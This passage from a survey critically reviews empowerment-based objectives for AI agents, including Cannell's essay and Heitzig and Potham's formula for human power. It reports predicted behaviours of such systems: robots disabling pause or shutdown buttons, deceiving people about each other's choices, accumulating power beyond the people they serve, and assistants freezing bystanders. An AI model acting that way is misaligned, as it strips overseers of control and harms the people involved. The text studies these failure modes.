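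The formula does not support such a strong conclusion, because closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment accurate but does not increase empowerment itself. Suppose a robot's actions can carry 3 bits into its later observations and the gap is 1 bit. Learning closes the gap and raises the robot's variational empowerment from 2 bits to 3. If the same robot is locked in a cupboard where its actions have no effect, learning raises the figure from −1 to 0 but does not help the robot get out.

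Hayashi and Takahashi also argue informally for an intrinsic drive towards empowerment. In their example, an agent must choose between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has a lot of control and one where it has little. An agent that values empowerment will choose the first because it may discover better strategies there. But if those strategies would bring more reward later, an agent that cares only about long-term reward has the same reason to choose it, and for that agent the reason is instrumental. The argument for an intrinsic drive is much stronger for agents whose designers have added empowerment to their rewards. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that such a drive could be dangerous even in an AI scientist that seeks the truth out of pure curiosity.

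### Capacity as a bonus alongside a task

Hayashi and Takahashi also make a more modest case for empowerment, as a bonus that helps an agent explore while it learns a task. Unlike AIXI, a practical agent cannot consider every possible future, so it may settle for a poor source of reward because it never finds a better one. The bonus draws it towards places where it can try many things. The designer can reduce the bonus over time so that the agent eventually focuses mainly on the task.

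For example, suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step in a small room where it has 1 bit of empowerment. A nearby hall offers 3 bits but no known reward. With a bonus of b per bit, the robot prefers the hall when 3b > 0.5 + b, or b > 0.25. If the designer starts with b = 0.5 and gradually lowers it to zero, the robot will first go into the hall. If it finds a reward of 1 per step there, it will stay after the bonus is gone. If it finds nothing, it will return to the room once b falls below 0.25. With b fixed at 0.5, it would stay in the empty hall indefinitely.

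This use of capacity avoids most of the problems with postponement because the agent has a task to use its capacity on. The bonus is less reliable for exploration, so Jung and colleagues had to add a separate reward for trying actions with uncertain results. Curiosity may be better for finding unknown places, while empowerment helps an agent avoid getting stuck on the way.

The guarantee that the agent will eventually perform as well as AIXI also rests on very idealised assumptions. Hayashi and Takahashi assume unlimited computing power and memory, and a true environment that is among the agent's hypotheses. They report no experiments. The guarantee covers only performance in the limit, so the agent could behave badly for a long time first. If the robot locks everyone else out of the hall while the bonus is high, reducing the bonus later will not by itself make the robot unlock the door.

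## Maximising the capacity of other people

A robot that values only its own capacity has no reason to unlock a door for someone else unless it gains something by doing so. Several researchers have instead made other people's capacity the target, so that the agent maximises what people can achieve without trying to learn what they want. People then supply the goal that a capacity-maximiser lacks, by choosing among the options the robot keeps open.

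### From the three laws of robotics to a lunar lander

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics, Isaac Asimov's fictional rules about protecting people, obeying them and staying intact. They considered a single human, whose empowerment is again a channel capacity, but now with the human's actions as the input.

A person's capacity to achieve goals is hard to compute. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues used a substitute. Heitzig and Potham describe it as measuring how much the final states vary when the person acts at random. Someone in the middle of an open floor ends up in many more places than someone hemmed in by boxes, who can hardly move. The substitute is imperfect because an icy floor also scatters people without giving them any control.

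Du and colleagues tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently. A copilot program could adjust the pilot's controls. Its reward was the game's own reward plus a bonus for the pilot's empowerment. Jacob Cannell, who defends the approach in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), points out that with a suitable bonus the copilot steadied the craft and helped people land. But when the bonus was too large, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft close to the ground has fewer places to go. Zhao, a critic of the approach, takes this as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell replies that the bonus was badly set and the game too short. He argues that on a long mission with limited fuel, the craft would have to land to preserve the pilot's options.

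Cannell may be right about a longer game, but the helpful copilot was also rewarded for landing, so the experiment supports adding empowerment to a known goal more than replacing the goal with empowerment.

Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues instead counted the states that another agent could reach. Their assistant opened a door for a "leader" and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way so that the leader could collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the leader would have had fewer places to go inside. In a game of tag, assistants that protected the leader's choices did better than ones trained directly on the task. Cannell attributes this to more frequent feedback.

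*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) extends the approach to settings with too many states to list. It uses the learned estimate of empowerment described earlier to train the assistant to increase the influence of the human's actions on what happens later.

### Cannell's argument and its critics

Cannell thinks that a safe AI only has to empower people and does not need a detailed model of human values. The argument is that almost all long-term goals converge on much the same means, so an AI that secures those means for people serves their goals, whatever they are. An advanced AI will also need a model of itself and of others, and a selfish AI will need a workable estimate of its own empowerment. Cannell concludes that an altruistic AI differs from a selfish one mainly in whose empowerment it pursues, so most technical obstacles to building an altruistic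 AI are also obstacles to building a selfish one.

Cannell's central claim is that, as the discount factor approaches 1, a plan that maximises a person's power becomes the same as one that maximises what the person values. The title includes "almost" because the AI would still have to learn what people like in order to provide near-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone.

The limit does not hold in general when some outcomes are permanent. A patient traveller who wants to live in Oslo will eventually board the train, but would never board it under a plan that maximises the traveller's options. A more patient traveller has reason to prepare for longer, but also gives more weight to the years spent in Oslo. In Tarsney's example of the two rooms, even the preparation can depend on the goal.

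Readers of the essay raised the same problem in practical terms. One feared an AI that would want people to gather resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that long-term thinking favours saving, and suggested giving the AI a discount rate closer to a human's. Zhao doubted that anybody could choose the cut-off well, because a short one makes the AI short-sighted and a long one makes it hoard.

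Another reader objected that an AI that wants a person to be powerful has a reason to persuade or alter them until they want power for its own sake, whether they started as a saint or a sadist. The reader compared this change in people's values to rivers running into the sea, where nobody can tell which river the water came from. Cannell answered that the AI has to preserve the person's identity, and that a superhuman AI would get further by producing wealth itself than by brainwashing anyone. The critic replied that this makes identity only a constraint, and that the AI will change whatever the constraint does not protect. Cannell's essay accepts that optimising only for empowerment might eventually remove some human values, though not most of them.

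Someone else imagined a person who decides to die after a full life of 500 years. An AI that maximises the person's empowerment would never agree, because the dead have none. Cannell thinks that a well-aligned AI would prevent suicide anyway, because most suicidal people would rather be rid of their suffering than die. A reader responded that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice. This disagreement is about values, which the proposal was supposed to leave to the person concerned.

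The most technical objection is that people can have great empowerment without knowing how to use it. In Yudkowsky's encryption box example, an AI forces someone to sit at a machine that encrypts their keystrokes and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every sequence of keys leads to a different universe, so the person's empowerment is enormous. Cannell had noticed a milder case. Anyone who typed the right string of characters could transfer billions in cryptocurrency to themselves, so a naive calculation counts that money as already theirs. He suggests counting only what an agent could realistically work out. That would solve the problem with the machine, but the AI would then have to model human limitations as well as the world.

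Even if the argument succeeds, an AI that wants to empower people will, as Cannell points out, first increase its own power so that it can help them better. It will therefore look much like a selfish AI for a long time, and people will not be able to tell from its words and actions which kind it is. Cannell hopes that they will be able to tell by testing it in simulated worlds and using tools to inspect its internal workings.

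### An objective for a whole population

Heitzig and Potham's measure of one person's power accounts for human limitations, including mistakes. The robot's model of people also covers their habits and what they expect of one another. After calculating each person's power, the robot has to combine the results across people, time and uncertain futures.

Adding up everyone's bits would let the robot take power from the weak whenever the strong gained more. Heitzig and Potham instead use

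P = −log₂ [sum over people of 2^(−ξ × that person's power)]

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is positive and sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. If one has 1 bit and the other 5, P falls to 0.91, though the total is the same. Even if the stronger person had 100 bits, P would stay just below 1, so the robot can achieve little by making the powerful more powerful.

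Heitzig and Potham chose this form partly to protect a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to 0. But the protection weakens as the population grows. With three people at 1 bit each, still at ξ = 1, the robot raises P if it takes one person's last choice and brings the other two up to 3 bits. A higher ξ extends the protection to larger groups, and at ξ = 2, gains to three others can't make up for the loss.

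The formula also assumes a fixed list of people. Two people with 3 bits each give P = 2, and a third person with 3 bits lowers it to 1.4, so a robot that could prevent births would have a reason to do so. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population and about who counts as human will arise on a large scale. Cannell similarly expects that an AI devoted to a few named people might try to end reproduction.

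The next step combines P over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ {average over futures of [sum over moments of γᵗ × 2^(−η × P)]^ρ}

The positive numbers η and ρ make the robot less willing to sacrifice people's power at one time for more at another, or to gamble with it. For example, suppose only one later moment matters, there is one person, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1. An even chance of 1 or 5 bits is worth 1.91 bits, so the robot prefers a certain 2 bits, although the gamble averages 3. The axioms for these steps also allow formulas that would make the robot ignore such risks or seek them. Heitzig and Potham choose formulas that make it cautious because they mainly worry that people will lose power.

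Finally, the robot maximises L only softly. It chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power, in bits, that it expects after the action. An action that is better by one bit is 32 times as likely at β = 5 and only twice as likely at β = 1. Heitzig and Potham want the robot to maximise softly because their measure will almost certainly leave out some aspect of power, and a robot that maximised the measure fully might ruin whatever it leaves out.

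Softness also creates a risk, because the robot has some probability of pressing a switch that would destroy the world if it comes across one. In one example, the robot opens boxes of useful switches, and later boxes contain a larger share of destructive ones. A lower β makes it worthwhile to stop opening boxes sooner, but also makes the robot more likely to open another by mistake.

### What the robot would do

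In one of several small examples from Heitzig and Potham, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two unlabelled buttons. The person has to guess which button does what, so each task has an even chance of matching their wish, and their power is −1 bit when ζ = 2. If the robot simply does A, one goal is certain to be achieved and the person's power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a person who uses them correctly has 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to make its behaviour predictable and follow instructions, even if it doesn't know which task the person wants.

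It also has a reason to check instructions. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and loses 1% of a goal's value with every step of delay, obeying immediately gives each goal a discounted chance of 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.964, and asking for two gives 0.958, so the robot asks once. (The 2025 version of the example left out the delay in the first round, and its robot asked twice.)

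The only experiment used a small grid with one robot, one simulated human, a key and a locked door. The robot treated every open cell as a possible human goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped aside. Heitzig and Potham fairly call this a proof of concept. They did not compare their objective with another, and the grid had no second person from whom the robot might take power.

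Among the less welcome predictions is that the robot may refuse to let people pause it. In a simulated case, its help raises a person's baseline power from 90 to 100, and a working pause button adds 1 more. The robot leaves the button enabled if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. If it expects more frequent presses, it disables the button, because the person would lose too much of its help. People who are more likely to want to stop the robot are therefore less likely to be able to. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would lose its help permanently.

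The robot may also deceive people. Suppose two people can each yield or insist. If both yield, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one yields, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other with certainty. If both insist, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When they predict each other correctly, one insists and the other yields. The robot can raise P from −3.3 to −1.8 (with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1) by persuading each that the other will insist, because both then yield. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour.

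The robot can gain more power than the people it serves. If each box holds ten switches and a human can read the labels on only four, the robot hands over those four, keeps the other six, and moves to the next box. It may also give everything to one person if power increases more than proportionately with that person's share.

Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase human power as L measures it. This defence is weak, since they recommend soft maximisation because the measure is incomplete. They do call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

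### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that books meeting rooms for a manager may leave the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) studied such cases in 400 randomly generated layouts on a 5 × 5 grid. Each contained a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that moved once reached. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander counted as disempowered if its empowerment over the episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

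| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, user's empowerment as target | Layouts with disempowerment, user's goal inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's path. The empowering assistant assumed from the start that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. In this test, empowering the user was often less harmful to others than pursuing the user's goal, but it still did harm in more than a quarter of the layouts.

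Some assistants harmed the bystander by staying on its goal or standing in a gap between boxes. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user did not need that corner. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the comparison. The bystander is worse off than with an assistant that acts at random, which sometimes moves the box by accident, but no worse off than with no assistant.

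Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward. The sum weights both people equally, whereas Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to whichever person had less power. Neither method is easy to apply to a crowd, because the assistant needs information about what each bystander can do.

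### When another option does not help

Even when the robot is helping only one person, it has to decide when to stop adding options. A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment never has a reason to stop. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people choose less accurately from longer menus, and the best menu length is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β now measures the person's accuracy. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options.

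Heitzig and Potham say that their robot will avoid overwhelming people. But with 19 options, this person picks the intended one only 53% of the time, compared with 69% for ten options. The formula still scores the longer menu higher because the extra options outweigh the extra mistakes. Someone who knows what they want would prefer the shorter menu, as long as it includes the option they want.

Some options are dangerous. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. When the person has 100 attainable goals and the robot discounts the future by 1% per step, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. This protects people from accidents, but it also means the robot withholds an option because someone might want to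 use it.

People often give up options deliberately. Zhao mentions passengers on a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell replies that such people are usually exchanging one kind of power for another, since the passengers come back with knowledge and a good story. That may be true of the submarine, but a protest is weaker if the protester can leave at any moment. A measure based on goals handles commitment better than ordinary empowerment does. If "tied to the tree until Friday" is one of the goals, a robot that never helped with it would make that goal less attainable. The robot might still ask the protester for confirmation too often.

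Dependence is harder to detect from measured power, because someone who can get anything by asking a robot has high measured power until the robot breaks down. Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot assume it might fail. Suppose it can either do any of 16 things on request, which leaves the person helpless if it fails, or teach the person to do eight things alone. If only one later moment is considered and ξ, η and ρ all equal 1, the robot teaches when the chance of failure is above one in 15. They also suggest that the robot assume it might turn against people, which would give it a reason to leave them able to manage without it.

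Neither assumption addresses an objection from one of Cannell's sympathisers, who wanted to become more powerful but thought it far better for people to win power themselves than to be given it. This reader thought an AI that removed every obstacle would also remove most of the reason for having goals.

### A target or a limit

A designer can also give the robot an ordinary task and use capacity only to limit how it carries out that task. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018 for this purpose. The robot receives a penalty for every state that has become harder to reach than it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms and a vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. Breaking the vase makes the two states with a whole vase permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 if all four states count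 equally and travel time doesn't matter. Walking into the other room adds no penalty, because the robot can walk back. Comparing with the starting state instead would give the robot a reason to stop people from eating their lunch, because eating it can't be undone.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, uses a list of auxiliary goals that the robot is not trying to achieve. It penalises any gain or loss in how well the robot could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. If taking a master key raises the number of auxiliary goals the robot could achieve from two out of ten to all ten, the average change is 0.8, and the method penalises the robot for it. Relative reachability does not penalise taking the key, because no state becomes harder to reach.

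When capacity is used as a limit, it no longer has to provide the robot's purpose, so the robot has no reason to postpone its task forever or to gather options it will not use. A crude list of goals also does less damage. If the list leaves out the vase, the robot may break it carelessly, but it gains nothing from breaking it. But a robot that does nothing incurs no penalty, so the limit gives it no reason to free a bystander who is already trapped.

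Both penalties also concern what the robot can do or which states remain reachable, and neither directly measures what people can do. Yang and colleagues explain why this matters. Suppose a robot starts opening and closing a door on its own schedule, and the handle no longer works for anyone else. The door can still be open or closed, so the same states may remain reachable, but the people in the building can no longer control it.

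Heitzig and Potham describe a limit based on human power instead. The robot may take an action only if the expected long-term result is at least as good as keeping everyone's combined power at its present level. Within that limit, it can help its user with whatever the user wants. This would give bystanders some protection from someone else's assistant. But it protects the population as a whole, so the robot could still take away one person's last choice if enough others gained power. The rule may also be impossible to follow. If a flood is about to reduce everyone's power whatever the robot does, the rule forbids every action, including the ones that would save the most people.
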